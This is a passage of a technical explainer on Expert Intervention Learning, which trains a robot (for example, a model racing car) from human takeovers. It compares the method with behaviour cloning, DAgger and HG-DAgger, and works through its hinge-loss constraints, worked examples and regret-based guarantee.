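# Human takeovers as implicit constraints on a robot's policy: Expert Intervention Learning and its successors

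## What a human takeover can tell a learning robot

In learning from interventions, a robot acts on its own while a person watches. When its behaviour becomes unacceptable, the person takes control, repairs the situation and gives control back. The record of the session then serves as training data. This is a form of interactive imitation learning, which *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines as methods in which a teacher stays involved while a system learns to make a sequence of decisions. Earlier methods of learning from interventions mostly trained on what the person did while in control. Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), published in 2020 by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington, also uses when the person stepped in and when they did not.

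A model racing car is learning to drive round a track while a person holds the remote control. The person leaves it alone as long as the driving is acceptable. When the car begins to skid towards the edge on a bend, the person takes over, steers it back to the middle and lets it drive itself again. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the EIL paper, uses a similar run with a rally car to motivate its method.

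At each step of the run, the car is in a state s (its position, heading and speed) and takes an action a (a steering and throttle command). The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. The skidding run consists of three consecutive trajectories, first the robot's, then the person's, then the robot's again. The takeover is the person's trajectory together with the moment it begins.

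### Copying the expert

The simplest way to train the car is behaviour cloning, which needs no takeovers. An expert drives the whole time, and a supervised learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. But supervised learning assumes that the examples met in use will resemble those in training. A driving policy breaks that assumption because each action affects which state comes next.

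Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If every mistake stayed isolated, a run of T steps would contain about Tε of them. But a mistake can take the car to a part of the track where the expert never drove. The training data doesn't determine what the policy does there, and in the worst case it keeps making mistakes until the run ends. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability at most ε at each, and can lead to up to T mistakes in total, so the expected number is at most T²ε. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes stayed isolated. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, take this bound from earlier work by two of them and point out that on some problems the number of mistakes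 does grow with the square of T.

More driving by the expert doesn't necessarily help. Ross and colleagues trained a steering policy for the racing game Super Tux Kart on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Extra laps from the human expert brought no improvement, since the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of getting out of trouble. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program acted as the expert, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so its demonstrations never showed how to get unstuck.

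### DAgger and HG-DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. The expert drives first, and a policy learns from the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state it visited. A new policy trains on these pairs together with the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The data come to cover the states the robot ends up in, including those it reaches by mistake. In the kart game, with one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, the policy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen.

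Ross and colleagues also proved a better bound. With enough rounds, the learned policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most about uTε, where ε is now measured on the states that the learned policies visit, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one error is fatal, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over cloning disappears. The guarantee is therefore most useful for tasks where recovery is possible, which are also the only tasks where a takeover helps.

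DAgger's labelling is awkward for a human expert. In its purest form, the expert labels a skid by turning a steering wheel that is disconnected from the car. In a variant, a weighted random choice at each step decides whether the car carries out the expert's action or the policy's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) object to both arrangements in *HG-DAgger* because people need to feel a machine respond to control it well. A disconnected wheel gives no response. Under random switching, control jumps back and forth, the steering seems to lag, and experts may change how they drive to compensate, which spoils the labels. Spencer and colleagues add that DAgger wastes effort because it requires labels for states that neither the expert nor a good policy would ever enter.

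In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person decides when control switches. The robot drives until the person judges that it has left a set of safe states. The person then has sole control until they hand it back. HG-DAgger adds only the state-action pairs from these recoveries to an initial training set of ordinary demonstrations.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 expert labels, and then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag was corrupting the labels, but they did not test that separately. On a real car with simulated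 obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's policy had no road departures or collisions. Kelly and colleagues caution that the real car provided too little data for much statistical significance.

Their paper also contains a hint that the timing of a takeover is informative, although they did not use timing to train the policy. They represented the policy as an ensemble of neural networks and measured its "doubt" by how far the networks disagreed. They logged the doubt each time the person took over, and averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. When they started the trained policy in states below the threshold, its collision rate was about 12 times lower than in states above it, and it left the road about 20 times less often. Much of that difference is due to the ensemble's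 measure of doubt. But they set the threshold using only the doubt logged at takeovers, and it was also close to the best available threshold for telling free road from occupied space.

### What else the run contains

Put numbers on the skidding run. Let it last 100 steps, with the robot driving acceptably for steps 1 to 50 and sliding during steps 51 to 60. The person drives from step 61 to step 75, and the robot drives the rest without trouble. HG-DAgger takes 15 state-action pairs from this run and discards 85. There is usable evidence in what it discards, and in the timing of the hand-back:

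- The person left steps 1 to 50 and 76 to 100 alone. He or she could have stopped the car and did not, which suggests that the driving was good enough. It need not have been the driving the person would have chosen.
- Steps 51 to 60 led up to the takeover, and something in them was bad enough to make the person act. They form the pre-takeover window. Its length is a guess, since people take time to react and nobody marks the particular action that went wrong.
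- At step 75 the person returned control, presumably because the car was back in a state from which the robot could be trusted to carry on.

The 15 actions the person performed are explicit feedback, and what a designer infers from when the person does or does not take over is implicit feedback. Spencer and colleagues connect the two through a good-enough region, G, which is the set of state-action pairs at which the person is willing to leave the robot alone. They assume that the person does nothing while the robot stays inside G, and takes over as soon as it leaves.

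Explicit feedback gives much more information per step, because it identifies one command among all those available, whereas an implicit label only marks a step as acceptable or not. Implicit feedback makes up for this in quantity, since it covers the whole run and requires no effort from the person beyond watching. It also covers the steps where the robot was getting into trouble, which are missing from recoveries alone.

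### An action to copy, a reward to maximise or a constraint to satisfy

To train on a takeover, a designer has to turn it into something an algorithm can optimise. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all train the robot to copy what the person did in each state. This works well for steps 61 to 75 but helps little at step 20, where the only recorded action is the robot's own, and copying that would just train the robot to do what it already does.

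Takeovers can also be turned into a reward, for instance a penalty of 1 whenever a takeover begins and 0 otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm then tries to minimise the total penalty over the run. The penalty arrives at step 61, and the algorithm has to work out which of the 60 earlier actions caused it. At first it attributes part of the penalty to the action at step 20 simply because that action came before the takeover.

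EIL treats the takeover as a constraint to satisfy. The robot learns a score function Q(s, a), which ranks the actions available in a state, and takes the action with the lowest score. The constraints require scores below a threshold for steps where the person did not intervene, scores above it for steps in the window before a takeover, and lower scores for the person's own actions than for their alternatives. Any score function that meets these conditions will do. Two lines through a bend can both be acceptable, and the algorithm doesn't have to decide which is better unless the person demonstrated one of them. Spencer and colleagues justify this by arguing that a good-enough policy requires only the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a policy that is optimal everywhere requires asking the expert everywhere.

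A constraint that is either met or broken gives a learning algorithm no direction in which to improve. The usual fix is the hinge loss, a penalty that is zero while the constraint holds and grows linearly with the size of the violation. Suppose the threshold is 0 and a step that the person left alone has a score of 0.3. The constraint requires a score of 0 or below, so the penalty is max(0, 0.3 − 0) = 0.3. Training pushes the score down until it reaches 0, after which that step no longer affects training.

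### Silence as feedback before EIL

Researchers had drawn conclusions from a teacher's inaction before 2020. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied people who trained a virtual dog to chase off rats by pressing buttons for reward and punishment. The trainers often pressed no button. The researchers argue that the meaning of this silence depends on the trainer's habits. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and seldom punish, so a missing treat suggests to their dogs that they did something wrong. If a trainer only punishes, a lack of response suggests that the behaviour was correct.

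The model by Loftin and colleagues has two main parameters: μ+ is the probability that the trainer stays silent after an action they judge correct, and μ− is the probability that they stay silent after one they judge wrong. The trainer also has a small probability ε of misjudging an action. Silence therefore follows a correct action with probability (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− and a wrong one with probability εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−. For a trainer who mostly rewards, with μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, silence follows 14 per cent of correct actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones, so it is about six times as likely after a mistake. If μ+ and μ− are swapped, it is about six times as likely after a correct action. If they are equal, silence carries no information about whether the action was correct. Loftin and colleagues warn that an algorithm that assumes the wrong habit can learn much worse. They built a version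 that infers the trainer's habit during training, using situations where explicit feedback has already settled the right answer.

A supervisor who touches the controls only when something goes wrong resembles a trainer who only punishes, and whose silence therefore means approval. Such trainers were rare among Loftin's volunteers. Of 227 training sessions, the trainers mainly rewarded in 125, used both buttons in 93, mainly punished in 6 and were mostly inactive in 3. This rarity probably matters less for the racing car than it seems to, because Loftin's trainers had a reward button, while someone holding a remote control can only interrupt the car. The inactive trainer is a bigger worry. A person who has stopped paying attention also leaves the robot alone, and the lack of takeovers is then no evidence of how well the robot is driving.

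In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019), Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues had a robot learn from a human teacher with a tablet how to help children aged 8 to 10 with a game about food webs. The robot proposed each action to the teacher before carrying it out. If the teacher did not cancel the proposal, the robot treated the silence as approval and went ahead after a short delay. One teacher trained the robot over sessions with 25 children, and the robot then worked alone with 25 others. It reproduced the timing of the teacher's actions well, but not how often the teacher used each kind. The children's learning gains were no different from those of a further 25 whose robot gave no help during the game, so the study is stronger evidence that a robot can imitate a teacher than that its help improves learning.

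A veto of this kind comes before the action, whereas a takeover usually comes after the damage has begun. In Senft and colleagues' work, when the teacher chose a different action, the robot dropped its proposal and learned only from the teacher's choice. EIL would also learn from the rejected behaviour, by labelling it bad.

Both studies came up in the reviews of EIL, which Robotics: Science and Systems published alongside the paper when Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented it there in 2020. One reviewer liked the work but wrote that its "key insight", the value of implicit feedback, was not new, and cited Loftin, Senft and a 2017 paper by MacGlashan and colleagues. The objection is fair to the insight itself, but neither Loftin's buttons nor Senft's vetoes involve a person taking over a moving machine and demonstrating the recovery, and the journal version still calls the approach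 novel for real-time control shared between person and robot. The same reviewer also doubted the assumption that people take over as soon as the robot leaves G, and this objection is harder to answer. People are inconsistent, and G itself changes, because driving that a supervisor tolerates from a beginner may no longer be good enough once the robot has improved.

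## How Expert Intervention Learning turns takeovers into constraints

EIL depends on the assumption that this reviewer doubted. A learning algorithm can't observe what the supervisor thinks of the driving. It has a log of who was in control at each step, so it needs a rule for inferring good and bad driving from that log. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), the conference paper that introduced EIL, bases this rule on its interaction model. In that model, the person lets the robot drive while it is inside the good-enough region G, takes over as soon as it exits, and then brings it back inside.

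Since G consists of pairs, whether the robot is inside it depends on what the robot does as well as where it is. Just before a bend, braking may belong to G while full throttle does not. The robot never observes G directly. It has to find a policy that stays inside G, and its only information about G's edge comes from the places where a person stepped in.

### The objective

The setting is a Markov decision process without a reward. The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the robot receives no score for how well it did. A run lasts at most T steps.

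The log mixes states the robot reached by itself with states the person steered it into. If both counted towards the robot's performance, a policy could look better because its supervisor was good at rescues. Spencer and colleagues therefore treat the state where the takeover happens as absorbing, which means the objective counts the robot as staying there until step T. As defined, the objective penalizes early failures more than late ones. A takeover at step 61 of 100 counts as 40 steps outside G, and a takeover at step 91 counts as 10. The absorbing state is used only to define the objective, and the training data contain only steps that really happened.

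EIL then looks for the policy π that minimises

P[(s, π(s)) ∉ G] + λ · P[π(s′) ≠ π_E(s′)]

Here s is a random state from those the policy visits, s′ is a random state from those the person visits after the policy has left G, and π_E is the person's own policy. The first probability is the share of time the robot spends outside G. The second is the share of corrections that the policy would get wrong, which the constant λ weights. If λ = 1, a policy that is outside G 10 per cent of the time and disagrees with 20 per cent of the corrections has an objective of 0.3.

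Spencer and colleagues include the corrections because these help to regularise the learning (that is, they rule out some of the many policies that would otherwise fit) and speed it up. A robot that never left G would never need them, but one that starts out driving badly leaves G often, and at that stage a demonstration of how to get back is useful.

### Sorting one run into three sets

The algorithm can't evaluate this objective directly because G is unknown, so it estimates from the log which pairs are in G. An episode in EIL consists of the robot's trajectory and, if the person stepped in, the person's trajectory that follows. EIL labels as bad the last fraction α_L of the robot's trajectory (L for learner) and the first fraction α_E of the person's (E for expert).

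In the skidding run, the robot drove for steps 1 to 60 and the person for steps 61 to 75. With α_L = 1/6 and α_E = 1/5, EIL sorts the steps as follows:

| Set | Which part of the episode | Steps | Constraint on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Robot's trajectory, except the last α_L | 1–50 | Q(s, a) ≤ B |
| Bad | Last α_L of the robot's trajectory, first α_E of the person's | 51–63 | Q(s, a) > B |
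| Intervention | All of the person's trajectory | 61–75 | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ |

B is the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable scores. Its value is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to B and to every score doesn't change which scores are acceptable. Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. A new episode begins after the hand-back at step 76. It ends without a takeover, so it is sensible to count all 25 of its steps as good enough.

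Steps 61 to 63 are in two sets, so EIL trains the robot to copy the person's actions there and also labels them bad. These constraints are compatible. Suppose the person's action at step 61 scores 0.2 and every alternative scores 0.5 or more. The person's action is then the best available, but its score is still above the threshold of 0. This reasonably describes a car sliding towards a wall with someone competent at the wheel. The steering is right, but the robot should avoid getting into that position. A designer who thinks the person recovers almost at once can set α_E to 0, which removes the overlap.

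The pre-takeover window fits the interaction model less well. If people took over as soon as the robot left G, the robot would have been inside G until the last step or so before the takeover, and steps 51 to 59 should be labelled "good enough". EIL labels them bad. In effect, α_L compensates for what the model leaves out, mainly that people take time to react and that a bad choice can take a while to show. Spencer and colleagues say that the best values of α_L and α_E depend on both the robot and the person, and that poor values make EIL's performance decline gradually towards that of HG-DAgger, but they report no experiment that varies the two fractions.

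If the window is too short, some of the skid ends up among the good-enough steps, and training reinforces the behaviour that made the person step in. If it is too long, ordinary driving ends up among the bad steps. Defining the window as a fraction of the run also makes it longer in longer runs, even though people don't react more slowly in them. With α_L = 1/6, a takeover after 600 steps would give 100 bad steps. On the model car, the researchers avoided this by choosing α_L so that the window always had the same number of steps.

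Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, also treat the stretch before a takeover as bad, but they replace the system's behaviour there with the driver's. Their system is a cruise control that adjusts its speed along a known route when the driver presses a pedal. It extends the recorded intervention backwards along the road by moving each point at distance d to d − α(d_n − d), where d_n is the place where the intervention ends and α is normally 0.5. The end stays fixed, and an intervention 40 metres long now begins 20 metres earlier. They cap the shift at the distance the car covers in 3 seconds, so that a long intervention doesn't overwrite too much of what came before. This works only because a speed that suits one point on the road probably suits the point just before it. In a skid, the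 steering that rescues the car at step 61 could be wrong at step 51, so it is safer just to label step 51 as bad.

Bıyık objects in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that methods of this kind often treat every takeover as the same penalty and lose the detail of how the person corrected the robot. The first criticism applies to EIL's window, which gives steps 51 and 60 the same label, although step 60 was presumably much worse. EIL also doesn't distinguish a mild correction from a desperate one. The second criticism applies less well to EIL, since the intervention set records exactly what the person did.

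### From constraints to penalties

EIL replaces each constraint with a hinge loss:

- for a good-enough step, max(0, Q(s, a) − B)
- for a bad step, max(0, B − Q(s, a))
- for a correction, the sum over all alternatives a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)).

The penalties for good-enough and bad steps make up the bounds loss, ℓ_B, which represents the implicit feedback. The penalty for corrections is the classification loss, ℓ_C, which represents the explicit feedback. The total loss is ℓ_B + λℓ_C.

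A single correction can add more to the loss than a good-enough step because the classification loss adds up one term for each alternative action. If the robot has ten actions and the person's choice scores 0.1 above each of the other nine, the loss for that step is 0.9. A good-enough step that is 0.1 over the threshold has a loss of 0.1. The right λ therefore depends partly on how many actions the robot has.

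Behaviour cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all minimise only the ℓ_C term of EIL's loss, and they differ in who is driving when the labels are collected. If λ is very large, EIL becomes HG-DAgger. If λ is 0, only the bounds loss is left, and the person no longer needs to demonstrate anything. An emergency stop, which ends the run without a correction, would be enough to train the policy. Spencer and colleagues prove a theoretical guarantee for EIL, and a version of it covers this case.

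The ranking constraint is EIL's strictest condition. It ranks the person's action above every alternative at every step of a takeover, even while the person is still finding the controls. Some evidence suggests that real corrections are less reliable than this ranking assumes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of eight people supervising a simulated robot, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

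### A worked example with one wall

Suppose the score is Q = t1·x + t0, where x measures how close an action would bring the car to a wall, from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). Training has to find the weights t1 and t0. Let B = 0 and λ = 1.

The log contains a step that the person left alone, with x = 0.2, and a bad step from the window, with x = 0.8. It also contains one correction, where the person chose an action with x = 0.3 and the only alternative had x = 0.9. The table compares the penalties for two choices of (t1, t0):

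| Item in the log | x | Score with (−1, 0.5) | Penalty | Score with (1, −0.5) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Correction (person's action, alternative) | 0.3, 0.9 | 0.2, −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2, 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | | 0 |

With weights (−1, 0.5), the car steers toward walls because a larger x lowers the score and the robot takes the lowest-scoring action. These weights violate all three constraints. With weights (1, −0.5), the car avoids walls and the penalty is zero.

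The slopes of the penalties determine how training gets from one to the other. At (−1, 0.5), raising t1 by a small δ changes the penalty by +0.2δ for the step left alone, −0.8δ for the bad step and −0.6δ for the correction. The total falls by 1.2δ, half from the implicit labels and half from the correction. Changing t0 has no effect on the total at this point, because the penalties for the step left alone and the bad step change by equal and opposite amounts. A training step that moves t1 from −1 to −0.4 cuts the loss from 1.2 to 0.66, but the driving doesn't change until t1 rises above 0.

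Many other weights also give zero loss. For t1 = 1, any t0 between −0.8 and −0.2 does, so the log is consistent with a boundary of the acceptable region anywhere between x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. More runs would narrow this range, since each step left alone above x = 0.2, or labelled bad below x = 0.8, rules out some of these weights. The weights (0, 0) also give zero loss because none of the penalties requires a margin, but a robot with those weights has no preference between any two actions.

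### How a threshold changes what the robot does

When the robot chooses an action, it ignores the threshold B and takes the action with the lowest score. It does this even when every available action scores above B, or when several score below B and the person would have accepted any of them. B matters only during training, where it can alter the robot's choices in two ways.

The more direct way is to change how actions rank in a logged state. For example, the robot's action at step 55 might score −0.4 and the next-lowest action −0.1. Because the robot's action is labeled bad, training raises its score to 0. The other action now has the lowest score, so the robot takes it the next time it is in that state.

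But this depends on the other actions' scores. If the next-lowest score were 0.2, the robot's action would still have the lowest score after rising to 0, and the robot would make the same mistake again. The new bad label would then add no penalty, because the score is already at the threshold. If EIL stored a separate score for every state-action pair, a robot could repeat the mistake indefinitely. A bad label only marks one action as bad and doesn't show what to do instead. Corrections do show that, but only in the states the person drove through, which come after the mistake.

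Shared parameters make the implicit labels useful beyond the steps they belong to. In the wall example, the scores of all actions in all states depend on the same t1. When training raises the score of the bad step at x = 0.8, it does so partly by raising t1, which makes every action that leads towards any wall less attractive, even in parts of the track the car has never visited. The same principle applies to a neural network, although it shares parameters less transparently.

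The example also shows why the robot can't learn only from steps that the person left alone. Training could satisfy all of those constraints just by lowering t0, which reduces every score by the same amount and doesn't change any choice. The weights (−1, −1), for instance, give a score of −1.2 at x = 0.2, well under the threshold, but a car with those weights still drives into walls. A step left alone becomes informative when there is a bad step to contrast it with. Here the step left alone must score at most 0 at x = 0.2 and the bad step at least 0 at x = 0.8, so t1 can't be negative. These two implicit labels are therefore enough to rule out a car that prefers walls, even without the correction.

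That result depends heavily on Q having only one feature, and on that feature being the right one. Suppose the floor was also wet wherever the person took over, and Q had a weight for wetness too. The labels would then also fit a robot that avoids wet floors and ignores walls. A correction can help separate the two explanations because it compares actions in the same state, where the floor is equally wet for all of them and only the distance to the wall differs.

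### The training loop

EIL starts with three empty sets and any initial policy, then repeats the following for N rounds:

1. The robot drives with the current score function until the person takes over or the run ends.
2. If the person takes over, the algorithm records their trajectory as well.
3. It sorts the new state-action pairs into the good-enough, bad and intervention sets, which also keep everything from earlier rounds.
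4. It finds the parameters θ of the score function that minimise ℓ_B + λℓ_C over all the data so far, and the robot uses them in the next round.

At the end it returns whichever of the N sets of parameters did best on validation data, which need not be the last.

The rounds are necessary for the same reason as in DAgger: a new θ takes the robot to new states. Within a round the data are fixed, and if Q is linear in its parameters, as in the wall example, the penalties are convex. This means that the loss has no misleading local dips, and a standard optimiser can find the lowest point. Choosing the parameters that would have done best over all the rounds so far is a strategy known as Follow-the-Leader:

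θ_{i+1} = the θ that minimises ℓ_1(θ) + ℓ_2(θ) + … + ℓ_i(θ)

where ℓ_j is the loss on the data from round j. (The formula in *Learning from Interventions* adds up the losses of all N rounds, including rounds that have not happened yet. The journal version corrects this.) Someone who doesn't want to store the data can take a small gradient step after each round instead. The researchers also allow neural networks as score functions, although the guarantee then no longer applies because the losses stop being convex.

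As the robot improves, the person takes over less often, so most of the new data are steps where the person didn't intervene. These steps don't necessarily outweigh the corrections in training, because any that already score below the threshold add nothing to the loss.

Keeping all the old data causes a problem if the person's standards change. Suppose someone tolerates a wide line through a bend in the early rounds but takes over for the same line later. The same state-action pair is then in both the good-enough and the bad set. If it has n "good enough" labels and m "bad" ones, its total penalty is n·max(0, Q) + m·max(0, −Q), which is lowest at Q = 0 for any positive n and m. A single contrary label is therefore enough to pull the score to the threshold, even against a hundred on the other side. In practice, the effect is less exact because pairs share parameters, but it suggests that EIL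 has no good way to follow the majority when its labels disagree, or to give recent labels more weight.

### Why Q is not a value function

Q normally refers to the action-value function of reinforcement learning, and the abstract of the 2020 paper mentions constraints on a "value function". The researchers are more careful in the journal version, because EIL's Q isn't a true action-value function. A true one obeys the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the expected value of the best action in the next state. EIL has no reward to put into that equation, and its Q doesn't satisfy it. The researchers kept the letter because the robot still chooses the action with the lowest Q, much as a reinforcement learning policy picks the action with the best value.

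Giving up the Bellman equation makes training simpler. The algorithm fits scores to a fixed list of labelled pairs, as in ordinary supervised learning, and can use any differentiable function to compute the scores. With the Bellman equation, it would have to fit each score to an estimate of the next score, which changes during training.

The drawback is that EIL doesn't assign blame to actions before the pre-takeover window. Suppose the car in the skidding run enters the bend much too fast at step 45, and nothing it does afterwards can prevent the skid. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a penalty of 1 for the takeover at step 61 would pass that penalty back one step at a time. With a discount of 0.95 per step, about 0.44 of it would eventually reach step 45, and the algorithm would learn that braking there is better. In EIL, a ten-step window reaches back only to step 51, so the action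 at step 45 is labeled "good enough" and training preserves the decision that caused the skid.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (also an inventor of EIL) avoid this mistake (2026). For a setting where takeovers can be avoided altogether, they count an action as acceptable only if some policy can take it and still never trigger a takeover. An action that no supervisor would interrupt can fail this test if it leads to states where a takeover is unavoidable. Speeding into the bend at step 45 fails it, even though the person did not object at the time.

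Stretching EIL's window to 16 steps would make it reach step 45, but it would also mark steps 46 to 60 as bad whatever the car did there, including any braking that made the skid less severe. Separately from the window, the score on the model car reflected some future consequences, because its features described where each action would take the car over the next few metres. An action that led towards a wall could therefore get a high score before the car was near it. This helps only with consequences that the robot's motion model can predict, and only within the distance the model covers.

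## What the guarantee proves, and where copying corrections fails

Because each new policy takes the car to new states, parameters that fit the first five rounds of EIL might do badly in the sixth. Spencer and colleagues address this with a theorem that extends Ross and colleagues' proof for DAgger. Both proofs treat training as a game played in rounds.

### Regret and Follow-the-Leader

In round i, the algorithm picks parameters θ_i and the robot drives with them. The run then determines a loss function ℓ_i, which gives the average loss that any parameters θ would have on the steps of that round. The algorithm pays ℓ_i(θ_i). After N rounds, one can look back and find the single set of parameters that would have had the lowest average loss over all of them. The average regret is the gap between what the algorithm paid and what those parameters would have paid:

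γ_N = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ_i) − min_θ (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ)

An algorithm is no-regret if γ_N shrinks to zero as N grows. This measure suits a robot whose mistakes change the data it collects next, because online learning theory, unlike most learning theory, doesn't assume that examples come independently from one fixed source. *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2011) explains that the losses may even come from an adversary that reacts to the algorithm's choices. In EIL, the track, the car and the person with the remote control fill the adversary's role.

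EIL uses Follow-the-Leader, and Shalev-Shwartz shows that this strategy's regret depends on how much the leader (the best parameters so far) changes between rounds. Suppose each round's loss is half the squared distance between the parameters and a new point. The leader is then the average of the points so far, so the hundredth point moves the leader only a hundredth of the way towards that point. Total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

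### The proof in two steps

Let ε_N be the average loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight, which is the second term in the regret formula. Theorem 1 guarantees that at least one of θ_1, …, θ_N has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N on the states its own policy visits.

1. The lowest of N numbers can't be higher than their average. The best of the N policies therefore has a loss of at most (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(θ_i).
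2. By the definition of regret, that average equals ε_N + γ_N.

Suppose the losses in four rounds are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5. If the best fixed parameters would have averaged 0.2, the regret is 0.3. The theorem then guarantees a policy with a loss of at most 0.5, and the third and fourth policies both do better.

The proof works because the policy θ_i controlled the robot in round i, so ℓ_i(θ_i) measures that policy on the states it reaches by itself, rather than on the expert's states as in behaviour cloning.

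The theorem doesn't identify the good policy. EIL picks one using validation data, but a fixed validation set doesn't show how each policy performs on the states it visits. The losses recorded during the rounds do, though they are noisy if each round is short. Ross and colleagues point out that choosing one of the N policies at random gives the same guarantee, since the proof bounds their average.

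Spencer and colleagues' description of the result as "near-optimal" also needs careful interpretation. ε_N is the loss of the best fixed parameters on data that all N policies collected, including the poor early ones. A score function could fit the states its own policy visits very well and still fit the early skids badly, so ε_N may be well above the lowest loss that any policy could achieve on its own states.

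### Three versions of the guarantee

Nothing in the proof depends on which loss the algorithm uses. Spencer and colleagues apply it to the bounds loss ℓ_B (from the implicit labels), to the classification loss ℓ_C (from the person's corrections) and to their weighted sum:

- **Implicit feedback only.** Some policy among the N has a bounds loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, with both terms computed from ℓ_B. This is the version that covers emergency stops.
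- **Corrections only.** Some policy has a classification loss of at most ε_N + γ_N, now computed from ℓ_C on the states the person visits during takeovers. This is the guarantee for HG-DAgger.
- **Both.** Some policy has a combined loss ℓ_B + λℓ_C of at most ε_N + γ_N, computed from the combination. This is the guarantee for EIL.

The appendix to the journal version adds that the regret on each part also goes to zero. This doesn't follow for EIL, which trains on the sum, though it is true for an algorithm that trains on each part separately. If ℓ_B and ℓ_C are lowest at different parameter settings, the parameters that minimize the sum can leave a permanent regret on both. Because neither ℓ_B nor λℓ_C can be negative, a weaker result does follow: for the policy in the guarantee, each is at most the bound on their sum.

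### Copying every correction and still failing

The guarantee for corrections covers only what the robot does once it is in trouble. Spencer and colleagues warn that a policy with only this guarantee "may perform arbitrarily poorly" at avoiding takeovers, and their appendix gives a small example.

A robot starts in state s0, where it can go left (L) or right (R). Going left leads to s1, which the person finds unacceptable. Whenever the robot enters s1, the person takes over and demonstrates L there. Going right at s0 avoids s1 altogether. The robot has a choice only in these two states, so there are four possible policies. The appendix charges 1 for every bad state and 1 for every action that differs from the person's correction:

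| Action at s0 | Action at s1 | Bounds loss ℓ_B | Classification loss ℓ_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 2 | 0 |
| L | R | 2 | 1 |
| R | L | 0 | 0 |
| R | R | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger trains on the corrections, and the only correction is to choose L at s1. A policy that goes left in both states matches that correction, so its classification loss is zero, yet it enters s1 in every run. More takeovers don't help, because each one adds another copy of the same state-action pair and nothing about s0, where the mistake happens. The bounds loss does separate the policies, since it is 2 for both that go left at s0 and 0 for both that go right.

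The policy that goes right in both states also has zero loss, even though R is the wrong action at s1. This is because it never reaches s1, and both losses count only states that the policy reaches. If a gust of wind pushed this robot into s1, it would take the wrong action instead of recovering. The losses also don't measure whether going right completes the robot's task.

The example is a weaker objection to HG-DAgger as Kelly and colleagues published it, because their version starts from ordinary demonstrations. An expert who started at s0 would presumably go right, so one demonstration would be enough to teach the robot the correct first move. The example shows that corrections alone contain no information about how to stay out of trouble. Initial demonstrations can provide that information if they cover the states where trouble starts, which is easy with two states and much harder on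 a race track.

### Does EIL escape the trap?

The appendix compares the bounds losses in the table and concludes that EIL will learn to go right. Calculating those losses requires knowing which states are bad, but EIL has to infer this from the pre-takeover window. One referee asked Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues what would happen if the window had the wrong length and some steps were mislabeled. Neither of their papers applies the window to this example, though it is easy to do.

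The bounds loss of 2 suggests that the robot takes two bad steps before the person has control: it goes left at s0 and then does something at s1. If the window covers both steps, EIL labels the first move bad. If it covers only the last step, EIL labels going left at s0 "good enough" and trains the robot to keep its score below the threshold. The robot then enters s1 in every run, and every run adds another "good enough" label to the move that caused the takeover. (A person who took over the instant the robot reached s1 would leave it with a trajectory of one step, and a one-step window would then be enough.)

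The longer a mistake takes to provoke a takeover, the longer the window has to be, as with the car that entered the bend too fast. The model car's window reached back 15 steps.

Even a long enough window doesn't guarantee that the robot goes right. The bad label only raises the score for going left to 0, and if EIL stores a separate score for each action, going left may still have the lower score. The hinge loss would then be zero, although this behaviour has a bounds loss of 2 in the table. One remedy would be to start all scores below the threshold. Once training had raised the score for going left to 0, going right would have the lowest score and the robot would try it.

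### The missing margin

The table and the algorithm differ because the table counts bad states, whereas EIL minimises hinge losses. The theorem is about the hinge losses, so it matters how closely they track the time spent outside the good-enough region G. The checks below follow from the published formulas, but Spencer and colleagues don't make them.

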